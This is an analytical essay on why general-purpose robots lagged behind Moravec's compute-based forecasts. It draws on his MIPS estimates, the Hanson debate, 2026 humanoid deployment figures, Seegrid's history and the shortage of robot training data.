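# Why cheap computing did not quickly produce capable robots

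## What was forecast for robots and what has arrived

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places that nobody set up for it, without new programming for each task. Most of the world's robots are not general-purpose. The machines that weld and paint car bodies, for example, repeat a programmed motion at a fixed station. Factories buy such machines in large numbers. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, according to *Marketing vs. valóság* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. A general-purpose robot could go into a stranger's kitchen and wash the dishes. To do that, it would have to find its way around and be good at manipulation, which means grasping, moving and altering objects.

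Engineers have expected capable robots since the 1950s. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, made the most precise version of this forecast in the 1990s. He argued that robots were failing mainly because their computers were too slow. He estimated how much speed they needed and used the falling price of computers to predict when they would have it. His forecasts include dates and numbers that anyone can check, so they are a good test of the wider claim that capable software soon follows cheap hardware.

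### Why the easy chores are hard

In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described the result as a shock. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely. He rated the robot programs' performance as much worse than a six-month-old child's. The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. The only machine robotics could offer to find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

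Roboticists now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Things people find difficult, such as chess and calculus, are comparatively easy to program, while things they do without thinking, such as picking a sock up off the floor, are very hard. Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

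Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, later illustrated this with a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks. Computing power is water rising over the landscape, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. The metaphor rests on the large assumption that computing power alone determines what machines can do at every task.

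### From the retina to the brain

To say when the water would reach the peaks, Moravec needed to know how high they were. He measured computing speed in MIPS, or million instructions per second. For the nervous system he started from the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers in robot vision had already written programs for the same job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points of the image, about ten times a second. A well-written program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. So:

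1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain computes about as much for its size:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The second multiplication is the weak step because it depends on the assumptions that the retina is typical of all nervous tissue and that programmers will find programs for planning or grasping as efficient as the ones they have for detecting edges. Moravec offered one check, based on IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction,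 so the check adds little support for the estimate.

Moravec's ratio of brain to retina also changed. In 1991 he had put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, a tenth of the later figure. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he compared weights instead of volumes, put the brain at 75,000 times the weight of the retina's processing circuitry, and again rounded the answer up to 100 million MIPS. By 2003 he was calling the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". He believed that computing power for a given price was doubling every year, so a tenfold error would shift his forecast dates by only a little over three years.

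### The dated forecasts

Moravec thought useful robots could be built before computers reached the full 100 million MIPS. He expected four generations of what he called universal robots, each comparable to a more capable animal than the last. The first would run a fixed program for each chore. If a robot hit its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef, it would keep doing so until its owner moved the robot or the software company sent a fix. The second generation would adjust its behaviour using built-in signals of success and failure. The third would rehearse a task in a simulation of its surroundings before trying it, and the fourth would add abstract reasoning. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) kept this scheme but changed most of the numbers.

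| Generation of robot | Compared with | Moravec, 1991 | Moravec, 1998 | Moravec, 1999 | Moravec, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: fixed programs for simple chores | Lizard or other reptile | 1,000 MIPS, 2000–2010 | – | 5,000 MIPS, by 2010 | 10,000 MIPS, perhaps by 2020 |
| Second: learns from success and failure | Mouse or other small mammal | No speed given, 2010–2020 | – | 100,000 MIPS, no date | 300,000 MIPS, about 2033 |
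| Third: rehearses in simulation | Monkey | No speed given, 2020–2030 | – | 5 million MIPS, no date | 10 million MIPS, about 2043 |
| Fourth: reasons | Human | 10 million MIPS for a whole brain, 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 (hardware only) | 100 million MIPS, by 2040 | 300 million MIPS, by about 2053 |

The boldest forecast was in Moravec's 1999 article for *Scientific American*, which expected that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with abilities in many respects like a lizard's, that would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2003 he had moved the date for such robots to 2020. The computing speed he thought they needed also rose. *Rise of the Robots*, the magazine's 2008 reissue of the article, put the lizard stage at 20,000 MIPS, twenty times the 1991 figure, but still gave the date as "perhaps by 2010".

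The 1998 paper forecast that a home computer would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. That is a date for hardware, while 2040 and about 2053 are dates for a robot with a human range of abilities. The 2040 date, forecast in 1999, is at least ten years after the hardware date, so Moravec did allow some time for the software, though not very much.

This confusion has led to a common misreading of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as forecasting human-level machines by 2010. The sentence behind the misreading is about hardware. Moravec wrote that, if the trend held, a computer matching the human brain's ten trillion operations a second would be available as a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and as a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. This was reasonable, since by 1998, on his account, experimental supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already do a few trillion instructions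 a second. The book forecast robots with roughly human perception and movement in about half a century, around 2038. Moravec's mistaken forecast for 2010 was about robots taking out the garbage.

### What existed when the dates came

| Forecast | Due | What existed at that date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that find their way reliably around unfamiliar workplaces (1999) | Before 2009 | A first dozen warehouse tuggers that repeat a route after one guided walk | Met late, for single jobs such as transport |
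| Person-sized robots for simple chores (1991, 1999) | 2010 | Small vacuum cleaners | Missed; early trials |
| Small vacuum cleaners that map a home, at a consumer price (2003) | About 2013 | On sale | Met |
| Trainable robots with jobs everywhere (1991) | 2020 | Training in laboratories, few general jobs | Missed; the training is common, the jobs are not |
| Person-sized robots for almost any simple chore (2003) | 2020 | No multi-year commercial contract for a humanoid | Missed; early trials |
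| Robots that rehearse in simulation and are about as smart as monkeys (1991) | 2020–2030 | Not yet due | The rehearsal exists, the general competence does not |
| Home computers with 100 million MIPS (1998) | Before 2030 | Not yet due | Open |
| Robots with human-level abilities (1991, 1999, 2003) | 2040 to about 2053 | Not yet due | Open |

The row for 2010 is the clearest test, because the 2008 reissue describes both the hardware and the robots just before the deadline. Desktop computers already offered more than 10,000 MIPS, twice the speed specified in the 1999 article, and a laptop of about that speed cost $1,099. Seegrid, the company Moravec had co-founded, had sold its first dozen tuggers, which pull loads around warehouses and factories. The best-known household robot was iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, which Moravec called a "simple beast" in Scientific American because it moved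 at random and could get trapped in clutter. No person-sized robot was dusting shelves in people's homes. In Moravec's defence, most industrial robots still ran on processors of under 1,000 MIPS, so they weren't using the speed available in shops. But he had forecast that somebody would put such fast computers in robots, and price was not what prevented it.

The Roomba does one of the chores on the 1999 list, vacuuming, but that does not fulfil a quarter of the forecast, which was for one machine that did all of them. A robot vacuum cleaner rolls over a flat floor and brushes up whatever is underneath. It never has to grasp anything, which is the hardest part of the problem. Moravec distinguished these machines from his universal robots. He imagined a low vacuum cleaner, much like those sold today, that would learn its way around the home, fit under the furniture and return to a docking station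 to recharge and empty its dust. He expected such machines to lead to cleaning robots with arms for dusting and picking things up, and then to large machines for many chores, but neither of these later steps has happened.

His universal robot was also an easier target than a strictly general-purpose robot, because he expected each application to need its own very complex program, much as a personal computer needs separate software for letters and for accounts. The robots fell short of his forecast even with this allowance for extensive programming.

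The abilities Moravec assigned to each generation then arrived out of order, which his scheme gives no reason to expect. Developers in 2026 routinely train robots by trial and error in simulation, a technique he reserved for the monkey stage. A survey by *The Economist*, which the Hindustan Times carried in late 2026, described how robots learn gymnastic routines this way and then crash when they meet an unexpected kerb or a small child. Robots still lack the steady competence at dull jobs that he expected of the first generation.

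### What robots do in late 2026

Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body on legs or wheels, are the nearest thing on the market to what Moravec described, and a great many more of them exist than two years ago. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put worldwide shipments in the first half of the year above 22,000, nearly four times the number of a year earlier. The same firm broke the shipments down by use, and Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) reported the exact shares:

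| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Service and guidance | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

Factories and warehouses together account for about 3,900 machines. The five categories add up to 97.3%, leaving 2.7% for everything else, including households. The second category includes robots used to produce recordings for training other robots. Customers who are still trying to make robots work, or are studying them, make up more than a quarter of the market.

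Other counts differ a good deal. IDC (2026), another market-research firm, reported more than 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, with over 85% going to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The International Federation of Robotics found only 7,000 sold that year, according to the news site 444. The federation counts a robot as humanoid if it looks like a person and can work autonomously in places designed for people, and the autonomy requirement may explain part of the difference. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 units for the first half of 2026 and puts over 70% of them under industrial and commercial uses. The apparent conflict with Counterpoint may be mostly a matter of labels, since a robot that greets visitors in a showroom, or that a rental company hires out for weddings, is in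 commercial use.

Shipments don't show how many robots are working. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated in a Bloomberg interview that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only the low thousands did real work, according to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*. Zhou has a commercial interest in saying that today's robots lack good hands, but his estimate fits the Counterpoint shares fairly well.

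Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, has the best-documented commercial job. It moves plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse for the logistics company GXO. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment site's tally of company filings and press releases, dates GXO's contract to 2024 and calls it the first multi-year deal of its kind. Digit has since moved more than 100,000 totes there. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO, and neither company publishes an hourly rate. If three robots moved all the totes over about two years, each averaged fewer than fifty a day, which a person could move in well under an hour. Agility's total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. GXO's chief executive has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

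Agility reports that Digit is about 98% accurate "while on-task". Some Chinese factory robots do as well or better. Nexithon Technologies cites sewing robots that separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, and a humanoid that completed 2,283 tasks without error in an eight-hour trial. These results are good, but they come from narrow jobs at prepared stations, where ordinary industrial robots have always done well. A general-purpose robot has to maintain such rates as the task and the room change.

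The figures are lower for homes. Robots from Spirit AI, one of China's best-funded robotics companies, succeed 90% of the time at simple tasks in structured living rooms, its chief scientist Gao Yang told Reuters in September 2026. They still have difficulty unscrewing a bottle cap and doing tasks they have not seen before. A chore is usually a string of simple tasks. If each task succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, a robot completes ten in a row without a mistake about 35% of the time. A robot that attempts ten such tasks a day fails about once a day. Moravec reported that customers sent back robots that had worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He set the commercial bar at six months without a serious mistake.

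Robot makers give very different dates for household use. Gao expects robots to do simple commercial service jobs in about two years, but thinks household use could take at least eight, which means 2034 or later. The American company 1X has been taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, since October 2025. 1X (2026) announced in April that its California factory had started full-scale production, that it had sold its first year's capacity of over 10,000 robots in five days, and that the first customers would get theirs in 2026.

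The two companies mean different things by a robot in the home. The first NEO owners will get a robot that does only basic chores by itself, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article of November 2026. For anything it has not learned, the owner books a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who controls it remotely while wearing a virtual-reality headset. This is called teleoperation, and 1X also uses the sessions to train its software. In an early trial for journalists, a person controlled NEO the whole time, and it still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, took two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

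## The view that computing power sets the pace

Moravec attributed slow progress in robotics to a lack of computing power before he made his forecasts. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), an essay he wrote as a graduate student at Stanford, compared AI with early aviation. An aircraft is very hard to design around a weak engine. With a strong enough engine, even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can work out the finer points of lift and turbulence once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. AI researchers, he argued, had the equivalent of a weak engine and were spending years looking for programs efficient enough for slow computers, without any evidence that such programs existed.

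His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed at least 10 seconds to run one simple operation, such as bringing out fine detail, over a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds. Moravec estimated that human vision performs 10,000 such operations every second:

160 seconds × 10,000 per second = 1,600,000

He estimated that the PDP-10 was about 1.6 million times too slow, then lowered the factor to 100,000 because a program can skip some operations on some parts of a picture.

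His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level vision even on a computer a billion times faster. He also pointed out that if only speed was missing, a slow demonstration should be possible. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything human vision does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time without producing such a program.

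McCarthy's objection doesn't account for how faster computers help the person writing the program. When each run takes 44 hours, a researcher gets about 200 runs a year, which is very few for finding a good program by trial and error. Moravec argued in his essay that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest the next improvement. McCarthy partly accepted this, granting that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

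By 1998, some programs could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin in about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. Moravec judged from these that 10,000 MIPS would cut the time to a few seconds. Researchers can't test most manipulation this slowly, because a robot holding a slipping glass, for example, must respond before the glass falls.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS. He recalled that laboratories paid about a million dollars for that speed in the 1970s and a thousand dollars by 1990.

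| Period | Typical computer in an AI laboratory | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

As prices fell, laboratories bought more computers instead of faster ones. By 1990 they had all the machines they needed, so they used further price cuts to buy faster ones, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Robots improved over the same years. In the 1980s they could not reliably cross a room, and by the late 1990s some were driving across the country.

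Moravec thought that even decades of pooled spending would not have bought AI researchers a serious supercomputer, let alone kept it running. Renting one to control a robot made little sense either. Moravec noted in 2003 that a mobile robot's computer can at best replace a human driver, whose work is worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. Many researchers also didn't think they needed the power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec complained that the field had avoided the question of computing power, partly for fear that admitting the problem would make AI look impractical and cost it funding.

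In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, asked how an apparent exception fitted the story of 1 MIPS. He thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, a company that built parallel computers, and used a model with 4,096 processors linked in a grid. His program turned a robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings. The program had to repeatedly line up two grids of data in different positions, and data moved slowly between the processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 million instructions per second (MIPS) of useful work. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done as well with much less expense and trouble. He said that other users had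 the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

Moravec estimated that special computers for robot vision generally took about five years to become usable. In the 1980s, computing power for a given price doubled every 18 months, so ordinary computers improved about tenfold in five years. He still accepted that special hardware is sometimes worthwhile, and gave graphics chips as an example.

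In the same year as the Connection Machine work, Moravec found programming tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps a hundredfold, a gain equal to more than six years of hardware speed doubling every year. The improved program still needed about 1,000 MIPS to guide a robot at a slow walk, so computing power was holding it back. Without the tricks, it would have needed 100,000 MIPS, and the wait for fast enough hardware would have been much longer.

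### Many people trying many programs

Moravec thought a capable robot would need the right programs as well as a fast computer. He expected people to find those programs by trial and error, much as evolution produced animal brains. By his estimate, evolution took no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and it worked in small steps that each gave the animal some advantage. Cheap computers speed up the human search because many more people can take part and each can test more programs.

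Moravec also expected each small improvement in robots to bring more sales. With an ordinary computer, a person types in the facts and acts on the results, so the software company can avoid the hard problems of seeing and handling things. A robot maker has to face those problems, but every gain lets it sell robots for more jobs. Moravec told Walter (2005), in the *Scientific American* profile *You, Robot*, that progress would come from "a lot of engineers working diligently". McCarthy, by contrast, used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

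The market does reward improvements at single jobs. Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, says its Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). But Moravec expected small improvements to add up to a general-purpose robot. In evolution they accumulate in one body, because the same animal has to find food, escape predators and raise its young. In a market, different companies can keep improving different machines indefinitely. Customers pay for Stretch to unload boxes, so its engineers have a strong reason to make it better at that and little reason to teach it to wash dishes.

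### Hanson's questions

Hanson's exchange with Moravec, which ran from 18 to 28 March 1998, is still one of the best examinations of the argument. Hanson first asked whose computer sets the pace. If it is the typical researcher's, a funding agency could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it is the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show how fast such computers were between 1960 and 1990.

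He also questioned Moravec's choice of evidence. Moravec's examples of progress keeping up with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought them especially dependent on computer speed. They worked instead on problems they thought were held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, meaning the facts a program has to contain. Moravec's examples therefore came from the fields most likely to support him, and they provide little evidence about other fields.

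Moravec replied the same day. He wrote that if someone had confiscated the computers of 99% of AI sites and given them to the other 1%, each of those sites would have had a hundred times the computing power, a lead of about seven years. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. On the second question he partly agreed, writing that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

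Hanson pressed both points on 23 March. He argued that a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each ten times as much, so by Moravec's logic even the funding cut would speed up progress. He asked whether Moravec supported the cut, and whether he accepted that the work of collecting all that knowledge might not keep pace with hardware.

Moravec made his main concessions the next day. He wrote that if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations a second overnight, his estimate for a whole human brain, other bottlenecks would appear. He still thought computing power set the pace under the conditions of 1998. But he expected bigger AI systems to need much more attention to detail, experiment and data gathering than anyone had yet put in, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would do that work. This leaves a much more modest claim, that computing power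 sets the pace as long as it is the scarcest ingredient, and that experiments or data may set it after that.

The Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch made a related objection in April. He pointed out that the Fifth Generation project, a large computing programme of the 1980s, had promised huge numbers of logical inferences per second but produced little. Duch argued that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec answered that a mouse could not achieve human intelligence with a brain a thousand times smaller than ours, and that computers had been short of the necessary power by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that speed is necessary, but Duch had already agreed with that.

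### Ten researchers or a thousand

On 28 March Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation with full support, and that the price of computing halves every year. The workstation does 100 MIPS in year 1, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about 2²⁰, so after about 20 years a thousand researchers would each have a workstation with enough power.

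Moravec then fired some of the researchers and gave their computer money to the others. The total computer bill stays at $100 million a year throughout. With N researchers, each has 1,000/N times the power of a workstation, and the date moves forward by one year for every doubling:

year of success = 20 − log₂(1,000/N)

For ten researchers this gives 13.4, which he rounded up to year 14.

| Researchers | Computer budget for each, per year | Power compared with a workstation | Year of success | Researcher-years until then |
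|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1× | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 2× | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 8× | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 100× | 14 | 140 |

The earlier dates hold only if the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Ten researchers would have 140 researcher-years for work on which a thousand could spend 20,000. Moravec did not believe the ten could do it, because many discoveries depend on luck, and luck, he wrote, depends on having enough lottery tickets. Ordinary customers would not gain much either, since the AI would cost $10 million a year to run in year 14 and, with prices halving yearly, would not fall to $100,000 until about year 20. His calculation leaves the saved salaries unspent, but spending them on computers would bring success forward by only about another year.

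Hanson called this the start of a model. It omits how many trials the researchers need, what each trial costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. These factors can determine whether computing power sets the pace. Suppose the software takes 10,000 researcher-years of trial and error. A thousand researchers would finish in ten years and wait about another ten for the hardware. Five hundred would need 20 years, slightly longer than the hardware takes. It would take 125 researchers 80 years, and ten researchers a thousand years. Computing power would then set the pace only for the largest group. If the software took 100,000 researcher-years, computing power wouldn't set the pace for any of these groups.

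Hanson wanted a formula, which economists call a production function, that would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of computing power and researchers. Given this function, the number of trials and the expected improvement in hardware, one could work out the best research plan. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

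His point about the cost of a trial matters more for robots than for most software. Testing a chess program takes a little computer time, but testing a dishwashing program can also require a robot, someone to watch it and plates that may break, none of which get cheaper when the price of computing halves.

Economists have only recently begun to estimate such a function, and for AI laboratories, not robot makers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. The two replace each other easily in their main model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. Their data were limited, so the question is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI might take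 over research work but leaves the effect of a shortage of computing power for experiments to later research.

### Seegrid

In 1998 Moravec applied to DARPA, the US military's research agency, for money to develop a robot vision system. Three and a half years and $970,000 later he had a working demonstration, just as personal computers were reaching 1,000 MIPS. In 2003 he put his ideas to a commercial test by founding Seegrid in Pittsburgh with Scott Friedman, a physician and entrepreneur. "The computing power is here," he told Walter.

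The first product was to be a light cart, on sale within about a year. After a customer pushed it through a building once and labeled the important stops, the cart would make deliveries by itself. Its software would combine many imprecise readings from cheap cameras and other sensors into a reliable three-dimensional map, so it would need no wires in the floor or expensive laser scanners.

Seegrid did build vehicles that work like this, but it took longer than Moravec expected. In 2009 the trade magazine DC Velocity described two of them, a tugger and a pallet mover. A person had to position the forks under the pallet, and the vehicles stopped whenever they detected somebody in the way. Seegrid's *Trusted Autonomy for the Real World* dates the sale of the company's 100th vehicle to 2015. *Robots Already Are Driving Vehicles for a Supermarket* (Levin, 2015) puts sales at about 300 machines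 costing $100,000 each. The figures may differ because Seegrid also supplied navigation systems for other companies' trucks.

Tobe (2014) reported in *Seegrid files for Chapter 11 protection* that Seegrid had raised $61.4 million since 2003 and owed more than $45 million when it filed for bankruptcy protection. The filing followed a fight between the company's two largest shareholders over money and control, according to ABI's *Robotics Vehicle Firm Files for Chapter 11*, so it is weak evidence against the technology. By Seegrid's own count, its vehicles had driven a million miles in customers' buildings by 2018 and 15 million by 2023.

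Moravec was therefore right that about 1,000 MIPS and a good program could guide a vehicle around a working warehouse. But Seegrid's tractors and fork trucks have no hands, and they are a long way from a universal robot. Seegrid introduced its first autonomous lift truck in 2022 and a second in 2025. A pallet is one of the easiest things to pick up, since it comes in standard shapes with openings for the forks. In the more than twenty years since its founding, the company has become better at moving pallets but has not taken on household chores.

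### How soon is "soon after"?

Moravec never specified how long a delay he would allow between the hardware and the robot. That delay depends on how faster computers help programmers. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), Hanson noted that algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs follow) had improved about as fast as computers, and he distinguished two possible explanations. Faster computers might let people try out more ideas, or they might let people use better methods that they already knew but that small computers could not run. Robots should improve almost as soon as the computers arrive if the right programs already exist on paper. If people still have to search for those programs, the delay will last as long as the search, which can't be predicted from cheap hardware alone.

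Navigation gives a rough measure of the delay between adequate computing power and a commercial robot. High-end desktop computers had reached 1,000 MIPS by the end of 1999, when Moravec described the new robot abilities as close to commercial viability. Seegrid had sold its first dozen tuggers by 2008, about nine years later. At Moravec's rate of doubling, desktop computers would have reached 20,000 MIPS, his highest figure for a person-sized robot that does simple chores, around 2009. The same delay would have put such a robot on the market around 2018, but none was on sale then or is now.

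A defender of Moravec could plausibly reply that he underestimated the computing power required, and that manipulation needs closer to the power of a whole human brain. But he had already raised the figure twentyfold as the dates slipped, and nobody can test the claim if the requirement rises after every failure. His estimate for the whole brain, 100 million MIPS, is a natural upper limit for that figure.

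If computing power sets the pace, the groups with the most of it should have the most capable robots, and should be able to demonstrate a chore in the laboratory years before anyone can afford to sell a robot that does it. Giving a robot more computing power, without changing its training examples or sensors, should make it clearly better at manipulation. If well-funded researchers had 100 million MIPS for their robots for ten years and still could not get them to do simple chores reliably, that would be strong evidence against the view. It would also count against the view if extra computing power made little difference until researchers added more examples or a better sense of touch. Slow progress with cheap, weak processors would not count against it, because Moravec predicted that too.

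## The view that robots lack training data

Faster computers help a learning program only if it has data to learn from, and many roboticists now think robots have lacked that data. Language models had a huge advantage because people had already written text for their own reasons and put it online, while nobody had a reason to record how their fingers moved whenever they opened a jar. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest models now use tens of trillions, according to *How to Train Your Robot*, an article in the engineering newsletter Construction Physics.

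### Why text and pictures are not enough

Developers train a model by giving it an input, comparing its prediction with the right answer, and adjusting the model so that its next prediction is a little better. Text already contains the right answers, since developers can hide the end of any sentence and have the model predict it. For a robot, the input is camera images and joint positions, and the right answer is the next motor command. Each example has to match the input with the command, moment by moment. Roboticists call learning from such examples imitation learning.

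A photograph of a hand on a jar lid shows where the fingers are, but not how hard they are pressing or what they will do next. The written instruction "open the jar" leaves out even more. Developers therefore build a vision-language-action model in two steps. They start with a model that has learned from images and text and can already recognise a jar, then train it further on recordings of movement. The internet has plenty of material for the first step but very little for the second.

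### Where the recordings come from

Teleoperation produces the data closest to what a robot needs, because a computer can record the camera images and the exact position of every joint while a person controls the robot. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, compared this to puppetry, which also takes skill and patience, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). Each recording occupies a robot and a person, and the person usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so the movements are slow and clumsy. Construction Physics's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

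Recording people at work is cheaper than teleoperation because it needs no robot. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a seamstress who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour (about $1.40) for wearing a head camera while she sews. Data firms sell data from wearable devices for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour, while teleoperated data costs about 500 to 1,000.

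Much of the footage is unusable. The Huxiu reporter filmed about half an hour of chores such as wiping tables for one platform, which accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. The founder of one data company told CNN that he could use only about half of what contractors sent him (Yang, 2026, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*). Albert Causo, who runs a robotics company in Singapore, estimated in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* that five minutes or less of an hour's footage is usable.

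An unnamed expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 to prepare for training, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). If this is typical, well-prepared footage costs about as much as teleoperation, and the firms charging 100 to 300 yuan are selling much less processed footage.

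Even good video of a seamstress shows only how her hands move, not what she feels. She can tell by touch whether the cloth is aligned and adjust her grip. Software also has to estimate the position of her fingers from the video and convert it into joint angles for a mechanical hand that is built differently from hers. Special gloves and hand-held grippers make the positions more accurate, but they don't remove the difference between the two bodies.

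Internet video is by far the largest source of data. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry and stacking cups. But the video is two-dimensional and shot from arbitrary angles, and he did not expect software to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future.

Working robots can record what they do at no extra labour cost, but Goldberg noted in 2025 that companies saved little of this data, partly because most industrial robots repeat the same motions. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages, but nearly all of it shows package sorting. A robot that did many different jobs would collect more varied data, but its makers would first need such data to build it.

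| Source | Price or cost | Amount | What it fails to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 500–1,000 yuan an hour | About one year in the largest dataset by mid-2025 | Usually touch; quick, natural movement |
| Wearable devices | 100–300 yuan an hour, perhaps 600–800 fully prepared | Over 500,000 hours at one company by April 2026 | The robot's motor commands; usually force and touch |
| Internet video | Already exists | About 35,000 years on YouTube | Motor commands, force, exact positions in three dimensions |
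| Working robots | By-product of paid work | 22 years at Ambi | Unfamiliar tasks and places |

Simulation can supply motor commands in any quantity, but its physics is least reliable for manipulation.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

To express the shortage as a single number, Goldberg converted the text and images used to train a large model into the time a person would need to read or view them, and got about 100,000 years. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of contained about one year of robot movement, which a group of people had collected in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, robots would have as much data as ChatGPT in 100,000 years.

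He does not say how many hours one of these years contains. A calendar year has 8,760 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the target could differ by a factor of about four. Reading speed gives a rough check on which he means. Someone who reads 250 words a minute nonstop gets through about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. That is about 17 trillion tokens, close to what the largest models use. Someone who reads for 2,000 hours a year would get through only about 4 trillion tokens in the same period.

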